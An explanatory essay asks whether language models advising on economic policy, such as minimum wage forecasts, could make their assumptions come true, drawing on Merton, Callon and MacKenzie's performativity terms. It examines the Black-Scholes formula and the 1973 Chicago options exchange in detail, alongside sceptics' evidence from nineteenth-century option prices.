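# Can language models giving policy advice make their economic assumptions come true?

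## What it would mean for economic advice to come true

In economic sociology, performativity is the capacity of a theory or model to change the thing it describes. Since the late 1990s, some sociologists have argued that economics has this capacity because people who believe an economic theory, or merely use tools that embody it, may behave in ways that bring the economy closer to the theory. Their best-known example is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The question now arises again with language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because officials and members of the public can ask them about economic policy, and the answers contain assumptions about how economies work.

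An official in a labour ministry who has to brief a minister on a proposed rise in the minimum wage might ask a chatbot whether it will cut jobs. The chatbot might reply that the rise will probably cut jobs because some employers will hire fewer people, that young and unskilled workers are most exposed, and that a smaller rise would be safer. This answer is not absurd, but it assumes that employers compete hard for workers and already pay roughly what each worker's output is worth, so a higher legal wage makes some workers too expensive to employ. In another model economists use, employers have enough power over local workers to hold pay below that level, and a moderate rise can leave employment unchanged or even increase it. The official cannot tell from the reply that there was a choice between the two models.

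### Prophecies and theories

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that produces its own evidence. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief true. His example is an invented bank, the Last National, which is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails because, like any bank, it cannot repay everyone at once. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right from the start.

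Merton's main subject was race, and his example of union exclusion is closer to policy advice than the bank example is. White trade unionists believed that Black workers were naturally inclined to break strikes, so they kept them out of the unions. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of the unions and many jobs could find work only with employers facing strikes, so the exclusion produced the strikebreaking that seemed to justify it. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Merton doubted that education alone could break such circles and put more faith in changing institutions. Bank suspensions in the United States fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 to 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress created federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws.

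Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets a stricter test. Someone must act on the belief, the action must make the belief true rather than merely seem true, and a different belief would have had to lead to a different result. At least some of the people involved must also mistake the belief for a mere reflection of the facts it helped to cause. To assess Merton's example of the bank run, Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, and reports scant evidence that runs often brought down solvent banks; the banks that failed already differed from the ones that survived. Self-fulfilling beliefs are therefore possible, but rarer than the fame of the idea suggests. The same caution applies to theories, since a theory may fit the world simply because it was already right.

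In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon made a much larger claim, that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it ...". One of his illustrations is a strawberry auction that opened in 1981 at Fontaines-en-Sologne in France. It replaced personal dealings between growers and buyers with impersonal trade, in a warehouse where batches lay side by side and the price fell until someone bid. Callon argued that the self-interested calculators of economics textbooks do not exist naturally, and that it takes a room and equipment like these to produce them. Santos and Rodrigues (2009), in *Economics as Social Engineering?*, were unconvinced and distinguished two claims in Callon's work. The first is that economists can make their theories true by building markets to match, which they thought happens rarely if at all. The second is that economics plays some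 part in building markets, which they thought nearly trivial. They accused Callon of using evidence for the second claim to support the first. It would be easy to make the same mistake with chatbots by treating evidence that people use them as evidence that they are remaking the economy.

### MacKenzie's four terms

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, divided the idea into types, which helps to prevent this. His definitions, which Mäki (2013) quotes in full in *Performativity*, distinguish the types by the effect of using a theory. Invented examples about the minimum wage can illustrate each one.

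Generic performativity means only that people in the economy, or those who regulate it, use a piece of economics. The official does this by pasting the chatbot's forecast into the briefing. Effective performativity means that the use affects the economy. In this case, the minister reads the briefing and halves the rise, so some people earn less than they would have.

Barnesian performativity is the strong case, in which using a theory makes the economy more like the theory. MacKenzie named it after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Suppose employers have been asking chatbots too. They are told that a higher minimum wage means fewer staff, take this as the normal response, and order self-service tills as soon as the government announces a rise. They then cut jobs they would otherwise have kept. MacKenzie's prime candidate is the Black-Scholes formula. Traders used it to find mispriced options,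 which helped push prices towards the formula.

Counterperformativity, by contrast, occurs when using a theory makes the economy less like the theory. If chatbots told every government that minimum wages never cause job losses, governments that trusted them might keep raising the minimum wage until employers did start laying people off. The usual example from finance is a hedging technique, derived from option theory, that may have deepened the stock market crash of 1987.

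Critics have objected to both ends of this scheme. Mäki objects to the word "performative", which the philosopher J. L. Austin coined for utterances such as "I promise", where saying the words is the act. Publishing a theory of wages does not create a labour market in that way. People have to hear of the theory, believe it and change what they do, which is ordinary causation. Mäki is right, though one can accept his point and keep MacKenzie's terms. The point is also useful in practice, because a causal connection can fail at any step, so each step needs its own evidence.

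The other complaint is that no failed prediction could count against the scheme. Organizations and Markets' *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), a blog post, called it suspiciously convenient that when a theory's predictions fail, the failure gets labeled "counterperformativity". This objection would defeat the scheme if the label covered every failure, but MacKenzie and the literary theorist Alice Bamford, writing in New Left Review, use it more narrowly. They say that models fail all the time, and that a failure is counterperformative only when using the model creates the phenomena that contradict it. One can at least try to check this by asking what would have happened if nobody had used the model.

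### How a language model acquires an assumption

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. They do not normally type in a theory of the labour market. The passages about minimum wages in that collection come from textbooks, newspaper columns, think-tank reports and arguments on forums. If most of these passages go on to mention lost jobs, the model will tend to do so too. Other things being equal, a claim that thousands of people repeat influences the model more than a careful study that few of them have read.

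Developers then train the model further on ratings. People compare alternative answers, or another AI system scores them against written guidelines, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that do well. Raters pass on their own preferences, whether for confident forecasts, balanced ones, or ones that match what they learned at university. This stage can weaken a leaning from pretraining or add a new one. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, a theoretical paper, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) assert in passing that large pretrained systems embed political choices about which texts to include and whose language to represent. This general claim doesn't indicate which way any particular model leans on wages, trade or tax, which only measurement can establish.

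The assumptions come in three kinds, and the official's briefing contains all of them. The first is a causal claim, that a higher legal wage reduces employment. This claim rests on the second kind, a view of how people behave, which here is that employers respond to costs and little else. The third is a ranking of goals. The recommendation of a smaller rise depends on ranking a lost job as worse than a low wage. Someone who cared most about the incomes of those who keep their jobs could accept the same forecast and recommend the full rise.

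A ranking of goals is neither true nor false, so it cannot come true, although more people can come to hold it. Causal claims and views of behaviour can come true, because the world can become more like what they describe. In practice these kinds of assumption occur together, and Biggs thinks this is why some theories move people to act when most do not. Neoclassical economics and Marxism both describe the world and present an ideal: "Markets are natural, and so we should create them!"

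Some suggestive evidence indicates that views of behaviour can be self-fulfilling. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which Marwell and Ames let people keep their resources or contribute them to a public good. A strong version of economic theory predicted that nobody would contribute anything. Most groups gave between 40 and 60 percent on average, while graduate students of economics gave about 20 percent. Many later studies have found similar gaps, but researchers still dispute whether studying economics makes people more selfish or whether the subject attracts people who already are. Even if the teaching explains the whole difference, the theory would have moved its students towards its prediction without making the prediction true. MacKenzie's wording, "more like", is therefore better than "true", because it allows for degrees.

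### Adoption, entrenchment and coming true

*How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) asks what "exactly is being changed" when performativity happens. For economic advice, this question has three answers that people easily confuse.

The minister may adopt the advice and halve the rise. That would show that the chatbot had influence, but it would not be evidence for or against the chatbot's assumption.

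The assumption may become entrenched, meaning it stays dominant in belief and policy whether or not the economy comes to fit it. This could easily happen, because a country that never tries a large rise won't collect the evidence that might contradict the forecast. The next official who asks then gets the same reply and has no local experience to compare it with.

Alternatively, the economy may change to fit the forecast. Employers and workers may alter their habits so that a rise of a given size destroys more jobs than it would have before the advice spread. Only this case counts as coming true. If the forecast was correct all along, job losses after a rise would confirm it, but the chatbots would not have made it correct.

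MacKenzie rejects what he calls the "crude claim" that any option formula could have made itself true with enough authority behind it. Healy (2006) discusses this passage at length in *MacKenzie's Engine*. Traders who relied on a badly wrong formula would have lost money, and the formula would not have lasted. An official who relies on a wrong assumption about wages suffers no such loss and may never find out that it is wrong. An assumption should therefore become entrenched more easily in a ministry than on a trading floor, but it may well be less likely to come true, because no one in the ministry makes a profit by pushing the economy towards the forecast.

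For language models to make an economic assumption come true, four things have to hold at once:

1. The models carry the assumption.
2. Their advice converges, so that different people using different models get much the same answer.
3. People act on it.
4. The economy moves towards the assumption as a result.

The models' advice must also have an effect beyond that of the advice the official would otherwise have received. Before ministries had chatbots, they had economists and textbooks, whose advice also rested on assumptions.

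It matters whether language models give the same advice, because one chatbot misleading one official is just bad advice, which governments have always had. The philosophy paper *Performative Power in Science* argues that the danger lies in concentration, since scientists with uniform views may gain more power over the world than the quality of their knowledge warrants. A handful of language models answering everyone's questions could be such a concentration if they agree.

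*The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review that MacKenzie co-wrote, lists conditions that a description must meet before it changes anything. The description must be credible and authoritative, its proponents must have legitimacy, and the people and institutions it is meant to affect must be receptive. In the minimum wage case, those people include employers as well as officials, because employers would have to change their behaviour for the forecast to come true.

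The last link is the hardest to establish. De Unánue and Sobrino, who have long experience of machine learning in government, claim "at least effective performativity" for the systems that agencies deploy, but do not claim Barnesian performativity. In one of their examples, a prosecutor's office uses a model's scores to prioritise cases, which changes which cases get attention and which witnesses are interviewed. Many more people would have to act on a chatbot's advice about wages before it changed what workers are paid.

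There are three positions on whether that link can hold at all. The first is that theory can reshape the world. MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* that option pricing theory succeeded because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. The second is Healy's, who suspects that familiar institution-building, such as founding exchanges and winning over regulators, explains much of that success, with the theory as one element among many. The third is that wide use can undermine a model, because people who all rely on the same assumption may together create the conditions in which it fails.

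## The case that a theory can reshape a market: Black-Scholes

The best evidence that using a theory can make it truer comes from the options market that opened in Chicago in 1973. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's argument in *Constructing a market, performing theory* is most surprising when applied to the assumptions of the Black-Scholes formula, because its inventors derived it for an imaginary market that was clearly different from the real one in 1973.

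### Pricing an option by hedging it

A call is an option to buy, a put is an option to sell, and the exercise price is the set price. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a call lets its holder buy the share for $100 in three months. If the share then trades at $112, the call is worth $12. If it trades at $90, the holder lets the call lapse and loses only what they paid for it. The problem is to work out what the call should cost today.

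Economists who worked on option pricing in the 1950s and 1960s mostly began by estimating what an option would pay on average. To do that, they had to know how fast investors expected the share to rise and how much those investors disliked risk. In *An Equation and its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) describes how Case Sprenkle, a graduate student at Yale, tried to recover these quantities from market prices and had to give up. Fischer Black, then at a consultancy, and Myron Scholes, a young finance researcher at MIT, found a way to price an option without them.

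A toy market, of the kind that John Cox, Stephen Ross and Mark Rubinstein used in a later version of the theory, shows how trading can determine an option's price. Suppose a $100 share can only rise to $110 or fall to $90 by the expiry date, and interest rates are zero. A dealer sells one call with an exercise price of $100 and buys half a share for $50. If the share rises, the half share is worth $55 and the dealer owes the option holder $10, which leaves $45. If the share falls, the half share is worth $45 and the dealer owes nothing. The dealer ends up with $45 either way, and so breaks even by charging $5 for the option. At $6, anyone could make a certain $1 by selling the option and buying half a share. At $4, anyone could make the same profit by doing the reverse. Such trading, which exploits price discrepancies for a profit at little or no risk, is called arbitrage. Only a price of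 $5 rules it out, whatever the chance that the share will rise.

Real share prices move all the time, so the dealer has to keep adjusting the hedge. The number of shares to hold against each option is the option's delta, which is how much its price moves when the share price moves by a dollar. Black and Scholes argued that a position hedged this way should earn no more than a riskless loan. They first justified this with the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory in which investors earn extra only for risks they cannot spread across many holdings. Robert C. Merton, an MIT economist and the son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, then showed that a trader who could adjust the hedge continuously would remove all the risk, so arbitrage alone would determine the option's price.

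Either argument leads to a differential equation, which Black had spent many days failing to solve. He and Scholes got there by tinkering. They took Sprenkle's formula, put the riskless interest rate in place of the unknown growth rate, discounted the result at the same rate, and checked that it satisfied their equation. For a call on a share that pays no dividends, which the holder can exercise only on the expiry date, the result is:

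C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

- C is the price of the call.
- S is the price of the share today.
- K is the exercise price.
- T is the time until expiry, in years.
- r is the riskless interest rate per year, continuously compounded.
- σ is the share's volatility, the standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of its price.
- N(d) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below d.
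- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

The formula also gives the hedge. N(d₁) is the delta, so the first term is the value of the shares to hold, and the second is the amount to borrow towards buying them. A trader can look up everything in the formula except σ, which has to be forecast. Solving the formula for the σ that produces an option's market price gives the option's implied volatility. Since σ describes the share and not the option, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, and this became the main test of the theory.

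### The market Black and Scholes imagined

In their 1973 paper, Black and Scholes listed the conditions they assumed. Four of them matter here, and MacKenzie calls the last three "wildly unrealistic" for the time.

- Share prices follow a lognormal random walk. Changes in the logarithm of the price are random and follow a bell curve, with constant volatility. In such a market a very large one-day fall is next to impossible.
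- Trading costs nothing. In reality commissions were high everywhere.
- Anyone can borrow any part of a share's price at the riskless rate. In the United States a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, prohibited investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and such loans cost more than the riskless rate.
- Short selling carries no penalty. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. American law restricted the practice, and lenders of shares kept the sale proceeds as collateral and handed over only some of the interest on them, or none.

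The cost of trading was a particularly awkward problem, because continuous adjustment requires an endless series of trades, and even a tiny commission on each makes that impossible. The assumption about short selling was also wrong, as Edward Thorp, a mathematician known for beating casinos at blackjack, had already noticed in practice. Since 1967 he had been trading on a formula that he had partly guessed. It was the same as the Black-Scholes formula except that it did not discount the option's expected payoff to the present. Thorp left out the discount because, in his experience, brokers held on to the money from a short sale. His formula therefore suited the market he traded in better than the Black-Scholes formula, which assumed that short sellers could use that money, as they could not yet do.

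Economists usually answered such complaints with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not its assumptions. But the formula's early predictions were not very good either. In 1972 Black and Scholes tested it on the 1966 to 1969 diaries of a broker in New York's small, informal options market. Options generally sold for more than the formula's price, and the errors varied systematically with the volatility of the share. Dan Galai, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, was the first academic to test the formula on the new Chicago exchange, using the first six months of trading, according to *Cboe Global Markets*, a magazine article on the exchange's history. His results, published in 1977, showed that Chicago prices were at first even further from the formula's than New York prices had been.

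### Black's sheets

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Its traders made deals by shouting and hand signals, and few of them could have solved a differential equation. Even a programmable calculator took a few seconds to work out the Black-Scholes formula, which was long enough to lose a trade. According to MacKenzie's *Is Economics Performative?* (2006), Black ran the formula on a computer each month for all the options traded on American exchanges and sent photocopied tables to subscribers. In 1975 a subscription for one company's shares and one estimate of volatility cost $15 a month, and one for 100 companies with three estimates each cost $300. Each sheet listed the formula's value for each option at a range of share prices on successive Fridays, with the delta in smaller figures. Traders rolled the sheets up tightly to show only the rows they needed.

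The simplest way to use a sheet was to copy its prices. When options trading began at the Pacific Stock Exchange in San Francisco in April 1976, Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who would later work with Cox and Ross, became a trader there. He walked up to the busiest group of traders, compared the market prices on the screen with those on the sheet, and found them identical. "I said to myself, 'academics have triumphed,'" he recalled. More often the prices differed, and traders used the sheets for what they called spreading, which meant buying an option that looked cheap and selling another on the same share that looked expensive.

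An invented example shows what this did to prices. A share stands at $100, interest rates are zero, and two calls on it expire in three months. The first has an exercise price of $100 and costs $4.98, and the second has an exercise price of $110 and costs $3.38. Solving the formula for the volatility that matches each price gives an implied volatility of 25% for the first call and 35% for the second. If the formula is right, at least one of these prices is wrong, because one share cannot have two volatilities over the same three months.

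For a trader who expects a volatility of 30%, the sheet lists a value of $5.98 for the first call and $2.50 for the second, so the first is a dollar too cheap and the second 88 cents too expensive. Their deltas, per contract of 100 shares, are 53 and 29. Black told subscribers to divide one delta by the other to find how many contracts to have on each side, and 53 divided by 29 is close to 11 divided by 6. The trader therefore buys six contracts of the first call and sells eleven of the second. If the share goes up by a dollar, the six contracts gain about $318 and the eleven lose about $319, so small movements in the share price hardly affect the combined position. If both calls later trade at the sheet's values, the trader makes nearly $1,600 before commissions.

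The trade can make money even if the guess of 30% is wrong, because it relies on the gap between the two calls' implied volatilities. If the true volatility is 25%, the first call was fairly priced and the profit comes from the second. If it is 35%, the profit comes from the first. The trade also narrows the gap, since buying the first call pushes its price up and selling the second pushes its price down. After some trading, the calls might stand at $5.38 and $3.02, which imply volatilities of 27% and 33%. Other traders with the same sheets will then make the same trade until the gap no longer covers their costs.

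These traders do not need to believe in the formula, and the people who trade with them need not have heard of it. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, emphasizes this. A model that exists only in people's heads can lose its influence when they change their minds, but one built into tables, software and routines can affect a market even when its users doubt it or do not know it is there. This is also a reason for caution, because the 35% might have been a fair charge for the risk of sudden jumps in the share price, which Black and Scholes had left out. Traders with sheets would still have pushed it down, and would have earned steady profits for taking on a risk they could not see.

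### Changing the market's conditions

Spreading moved prices towards those the formula gave. MacKenzie and Millo argue that three other effects moved the market towards the formula's assumptions, but the evidence for these effects varies in quality.

Black-Scholes helped make options respectable. Britain banned options in 1734, Illinois outlawed them in 1874, and the United States came close to a national ban after the crash of 1929. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator founded after that crash, was deeply suspicious of them. In *Creation of a Market Network*, Millo (2004) writes that the proposal for an options exchange at first met "an immensely hostile regulatory reaction". People objected that options were bets. Black-Scholes showed how to price an option and cancel its risk, which allowed the exchange to present options as ordinary financial instruments.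 Burton Rissman, the exchange's former lawyer, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes "was really what enabled the exchange to thrive", and that gambling stopped being an issue.

Rissman was giving his own judgement of events from a quarter of a century earlier. The exchange had also been approved and had opened before the paper containing the formula was published, in a journal issue dated May–June 1973, although drafts existed from 1970. Millo connects the SEC's change of mind between 1968 and 1973 with the agency's wish for more influence over the securities markets. Option theory therefore probably did more to help the exchange grow than to get it approved.

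The exchange did grow, and in 1975 it adopted Black-Scholes for its computerised price reporting, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Economic Evaluation of Organized Options Markets*, reports that by the end of 1977 investors could trade listed options on the shares of 217 companies, which together made up about 60% of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. It is easier to find someone to trade with at a good price in a larger and busier market, so this growth brought the market closer to one in which trading costs nothing.

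The formula also gave people the confidence to sell options for less. Earlier booms in options had usually faded, arguably because options were too expensive to be worth buying. The seller of a call can lose a great deal if the share price soars, and a seller who can't judge that risk will want a high price for taking it. A seller whose sheet showed that the $110 call was worth $2.50, and that holding 29 shares for each contract would offset most of the risk, could charge less than $3.38. Buyers would then make money more often and would come back. In the exchange's early months, prices did tend to be well above the formula's values, so they had room to fall. Competition might have lowered them anyway, since the exchange brought rival dealers together on one floor, and the sources MacKenzie cites do not separate the two causes.

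The third effect, on Regulation T, is the easiest to trace. A dealer who has sold one contract of the $110 call, with its delta of 29, needs 29 shares as a hedge. At $100 each they cost $2,900, and under Regulation T an ordinary investor could not have borrowed the whole sum. The exchange's market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, received an exemption that let them buy hedging shares entirely with borrowed money, as long as the number stayed close to the model's ratio. A market maker who held 60 shares on a hunch, instead of 29, would not have qualified. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow the full price of a share, and regulators now allowed this for market makers who hedged according to the theory. MacKenzie calls this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity".

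The exemption covered only market makers, and it did not give them loans at the riskless rate. But it is better evidence than the other two, because the theory's own ratio determined who could borrow. It also worked without any arbitrage, since a regulator accepted the theory and changed a rule to suit it.

Option theory was only partly responsible for the fall in trading costs. MacKenzie gives part of the credit to technology and to campaigners for free markets. The SEC was also fighting the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because it thought they put members of smaller exchanges at a disadvantage, a concern unrelated to option theory. The theory contributed later, among the large banks that sell options directly to other institutions. It allowed them to break the risks of thousands of contracts into parts, many of which cancelled out. This left the banks with little to hedge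 and few trades to pay for, so by the early 2000s the assumption that trading costs nothing was close to true for the biggest ones.

### Whether the formula caused the fit

Rubinstein ran the most thorough early tests of option-pricing models, using Chicago prices from 1976 to 1978. He took these from the exchange's own electronic records of trades, which were much better than the price quotations available to earlier researchers. The same option could trade at several prices while the share price stayed the same, so he used weighted averages. While Polaroid's shares stood at $37.50, for example, one contract of a particular call traded at $3.25, eight at $3.375 and one at $3.50. He also left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when orders held over from the day before and traders' efforts to reduce their deposit requirements distorted prices. MacKenzie reports that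 the formula's fit on these tests was "good, by social-science standards". The fit became even closer in the early 1980s for options on stock market indices.

The fit therefore improved after traders took up the formula, as one would expect if their use of it caused the improvement. MacKenzie cautions that this does not prove it did. There was no similar exchange without Black's sheets to compare with Chicago, and the new exchange differed from the old New York market in many other ways.

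MacKenzie points out that the formula's fit to option prices became worse again after the stock market crash of 1987 and stayed that way. This is hard to explain if, as a sceptic could say, the formula was always the correct way to price options and traders took a few years to learn it. It is weaker evidence against the view that the formula happened to suit the calm markets of the late 1970s, whether or not anyone used it. Researchers have also found the broad features of the formula in option prices from long before 1973.

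The design of Rubinstein's test supports MacKenzie's view, at least partly. Rubinstein was checking whether options on the same share implied the same volatility, and spreading traders were paid to remove differences in implied volatility. Thousands of such trades probably affected the result, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of the improvement they account for.

Even when the formula fit the market best, it came true only in some respects. Option prices and trading conditions moved towards the theory, but share prices did not get any closer to the lognormal distribution it assumes. The traders also did not become the purely self-interested people of economic theory. Members of the Chicago exchange spent a good deal of unpaid time setting it up, which a purely self-interested person would have left to others.

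### From price sheets to chatbots

A language model's answer, or a spreadsheet it has filled in, could play the role of Black's sheets, which turned a theory into a number that a busy person could use without following the derivation. Suppose the official from the labour ministry asks a chatbot to build a spreadsheet for costing minimum wage rises. In the cell for job losses, the chatbot enters a 2% fall in low-paid employment for every 10% rise in the minimum wage. The next year a colleague reuses the file with a different wage and never looks at that cell. The assumption now affects policy whether or not anyone in the ministry believes it, much as the formula affected traders who had no opinion about it.

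Some of the other routes have counterparts too. A forecast with a precise figure can make an argument about fairness look like a technical question, just as the formula helped turn an argument about gambling into one about pricing. The Regulation T route may suit governments best, because they make the rules. It requires a deliberate decision by the government but no arbitrage. If a ministry believed that employers respond to higher wages by replacing staff with machines, it might offer grants for self-service tills to help employers with the added expense, and more employers would then replace staff.

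The comparison lacks arbitrage, which accounted for most of the effect on prices in Chicago. If a dealer who thought the formula was nonsense had kept selling the first call at $4.98, people with sheets would have bought as many as the dealer would sell. If the sheets were roughly right, the dealer would soon have had to raise the price or stop trading, even without being persuaded that the formula was correct.

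Nothing comparable happens to a ministry that ignores a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot forecasts that a minimum wage rise will cause heavy job losses, and the minister goes ahead with the full rise. No trader can take the other side of a minimum wage. If the forecast was right, the harm falls on the people who lose their jobs, and economists may still be arguing about how many there were ten years later. Voters can punish a government, but only every few years and for many things at once. Investors come closest, since they can charge more to lend to a government whose budget they distrust. That gives a finance ministry some reason to share their assumptions about deficits, but it gives anyone little reason to change their view of how employers set wages.

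Arbitrage would also have kept a badly wrong formula from lasting. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published values twice as high, the first call in the example above would have sold for $11.96, although a seller could hedge it for about $5.98. Traders would have rushed to sell calls and collect the difference, driving the price back down. No such trading would correct a wrong figure in the ministry's spreadsheet.

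That leaves copying, which is how the traders in San Francisco came to match the sheet so exactly. If enough officials copy their figures from chatbots, many briefings could contain the same figures. But an employer who has never consulted a chatbot has no reason to cut staff just because officials predict in their briefings that employers will, whereas a Chicago dealer who had never seen one of Black's sheets still had to trade at prices that Black's subscribers had moved.

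## The case that institutions, not theory, changed the market

The Chicago exchange and the Black-Scholes paper both appeared in the spring of 1973, so either could have caused that year's change in option prices. Sceptics think that prices changed because the exchange let far more people buy and sell options in one place, and that the formula was a useful tool for people who would have traded there anyway. One way to check is to look at markets that had options without the formula, or the formula without an exchange like Chicago's.

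### Option prices a century earlier

In New York in the 1870s, a few rich men such as Russell Sage sold options through brokers to small speculators, who could buy options but not sell them. A one-month option always cost $1 a share plus commission, so the two sides bargained over the exercise price instead. We can still calculate an implied volatility from the exercise price they agreed on. If a share stands at $100 and interest rates are zero, a $1 call with an exercise price of $102 implies a volatility of 16%. An exercise price of $105 implies 24%, because the share price has to vary more for that call to be worth $1.

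Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, collected brokers' quotes for 17 shares, most of them in railways, from a financial newspaper of 1873 to 1875. He compared them with the prices of options on 20 heavily traded shares in Chicago from 2001 to 2004. Researchers already knew of seven regularities in modern option prices, and Mixon found all seven in both periods:

1. Implied volatility is usually higher than realized volatility, which measures the price swings that actually occur.
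2. Shares with bigger price swings have higher implied volatilities.
3. A share's implied volatility rises when its price swings grow.
4. Implied volatility changes slowly, so this week's figure is close to last week's.
5. The implied volatilities of different shares tend to rise and fall together.
6. A share's implied volatility tends to rise when its price falls.
7. The volatility skews of different shares tend to change together.

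A volatility skew is a pattern in which options on the same share with different exercise prices have different implied volatilities. Black-Scholes rules this out because it assumes that a share's volatility never changes. Yet traders departed from the formula in much the same ways, and to a similar degree, before anyone had written it down and thirty years afterwards. When a share fell by 1% for reasons specific to that company, its implied volatility rose by about 0.75% in the 1870s and about 1% in the modern sample.

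Options did become cheaper. For a share with a volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that the equilibrium implied volatility fell from 54% in the nineteenth century to 36% on the modern exchange. With interest rates at zero, a one-month call on a $100 share with an exercise price of $100 costs $6.21 at 54% and $4.14 at 36%. The formula's value at the true volatility of 30% is $3.45, so nineteenth-century buyers paid nearly double that value. A more cautious assumption about how closely the old railway shares moved together lowers the 54% to 45%, but the fall to 36% is still large.

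Mixon followed the options of one company, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990 to find out when prices fell. Their implied volatility averaged 16.2 percentage points above the share's realized volatility before the exchange opened, and 1.2 points above it afterwards. The gap had not closed in the two years before the opening, although drafts of the formula already existed, and Mixon concludes that the opening was the main cause of the fall. The gap also narrowed a little after regulators eased the borrowing rules for market makers. MacKenzie saw a direct loop from theory to market in that rule change, but McDonald's shares had just steadied after losing over 40% in a year, and Mixon thinks the timing may be a coincidence.

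This is a single company, and the opening day separates the two causes less cleanly than it seems to. In his chapter of *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu 2007), MacKenzie reports that one securities firm was already using the formula that morning. Mathew Gladstein of Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette had contracted with Scholes and Merton for theoretical prices. He found calls selling for 30 to 40 percent more than these and telephoned Scholes to say "Your model is a joke". After Scholes conferred with Merton and told him the model was right, Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with. Sellers like him would have pushed prices down just as Mixon's gap closed. Before 1973, a formula could also do little to prices because its users had no busy market in which to sell. Mixon accepts that Barnesian performativity occurred in Chicago, and differs from MacKenzie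 mainly over how much the formula contributed.

A market that had the formula but lacked Chicago's competition gives the sceptics clearer support. MacKenzie cites a study by Moore and Juh of options that South African firms sold to small investors. More than thirty years after Black and Scholes published, the prices of these options differed from the formula's by about as much as South African option prices had in the early twentieth century. MacKenzie reasonably concludes that the formula's power depended partly on exchanges where rival dealers competed at visible prices.

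### How much the word explains

Traders had also worked out much of the theory for themselves. Mixon quotes a Wall Street Journal report of 1902 that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered, because they had learned that this was profitable in the long run. A dealer needs the same half share in the toy market used earlier to derive an option's price. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe similar methods from a pamphlet by Higgins, who explained how investors priced options from a share's typical price movements. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford keep the idea of performativity but widen it to include rules of thumb and traders' experience, alongside academic models, as knowledge that shapes a market.

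This makes the idea safe from the London evidence, but it has a problem that Healy had pointed out earlier. An exchange exists only as long as people turn up and trade by its rules, whereas Halley's Comet would stay in its orbit if everyone forgot about astronomy. In that sense people "perform" every market, just as they perform a marriage or a religion. If the thesis means only this, it is true of any social practice and can't explain why one market differs from another.

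Healy looks for cases between this truism and the obviously false claim that any formula could make itself true, and finds one good candidate in Chicago, the match between spreading and Rubinstein's test. To Healy, most of the other changes look like politics and organisation, which sociologists could already explain. Even mathematically minded traders relied on knowledge of institutions. John Meriwether, who led arbitrage traders at the bank Salomon Brothers, said that mathematics was helpful but understanding a market's institutions was "more important".

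MacKenzie concedes that most of the changes that made the formula's assumptions more realistic had little directly to do with the formula. One of those changes weakens his own evidence from the early 1980s, when index option prices closely fit the formula. In 1982 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange started trading futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Buying one of these contracts worked like buying a slice of all 500 companies in one cheap trade, almost entirely on credit, and selling one worked like a short sale without the usual penalties. A dealer hedging an index option could therefore do nearly everything that Black and Scholes had assumed was possible. The close fit may be due as much to the new contract as to anyone's use of the formula.

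### Whether traders simply learned the right price

One objection is that the formula was correct all along and traders merely took time to learn it, which would explain the market's change without institutions. Healy thinks this objection has some merit. Black and Scholes made a genuine discovery, and any account based only on people "enacting" the formula leaves out the fact that it worked.

MacKenzie replies that the model's fit to prices worsened after the crash of October 1987 and did not recover, which Rubinstein confirmed when he repeated his test and found a skew. A sceptic can answer that traders learned from the crash how far shares can fall in a day, so the correct price changed. MacKenzie responds that the skew is too large for the revised odds of a crash to explain fully.

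Mixon's findings support both sides. If skews existed in the 1870s, then equal volatilities are not the natural state of option prices, which counts against the "correct price" objection. But skews also persisted in the years when the formula fit best. Mixon notes that they changed direction during the 1970s and 1980s, and that in Rubinstein's own data the skews of different shares tended to slope in the same direction at any one time. Spreading had therefore not completely flattened them.

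Healy compares the Black-Scholes formula to a trick in a game. Wittgenstein imagined a game that the first player can always win by a simple trick nobody has noticed. Once someone points it out, the players can't go on as before, and the game has changed even though the trick was always there. Black-Scholes could likewise be both a real discovery about the options market and a cause of change in it. This seems right, so showing that the formula was a good one does not show that it left the market unchanged.

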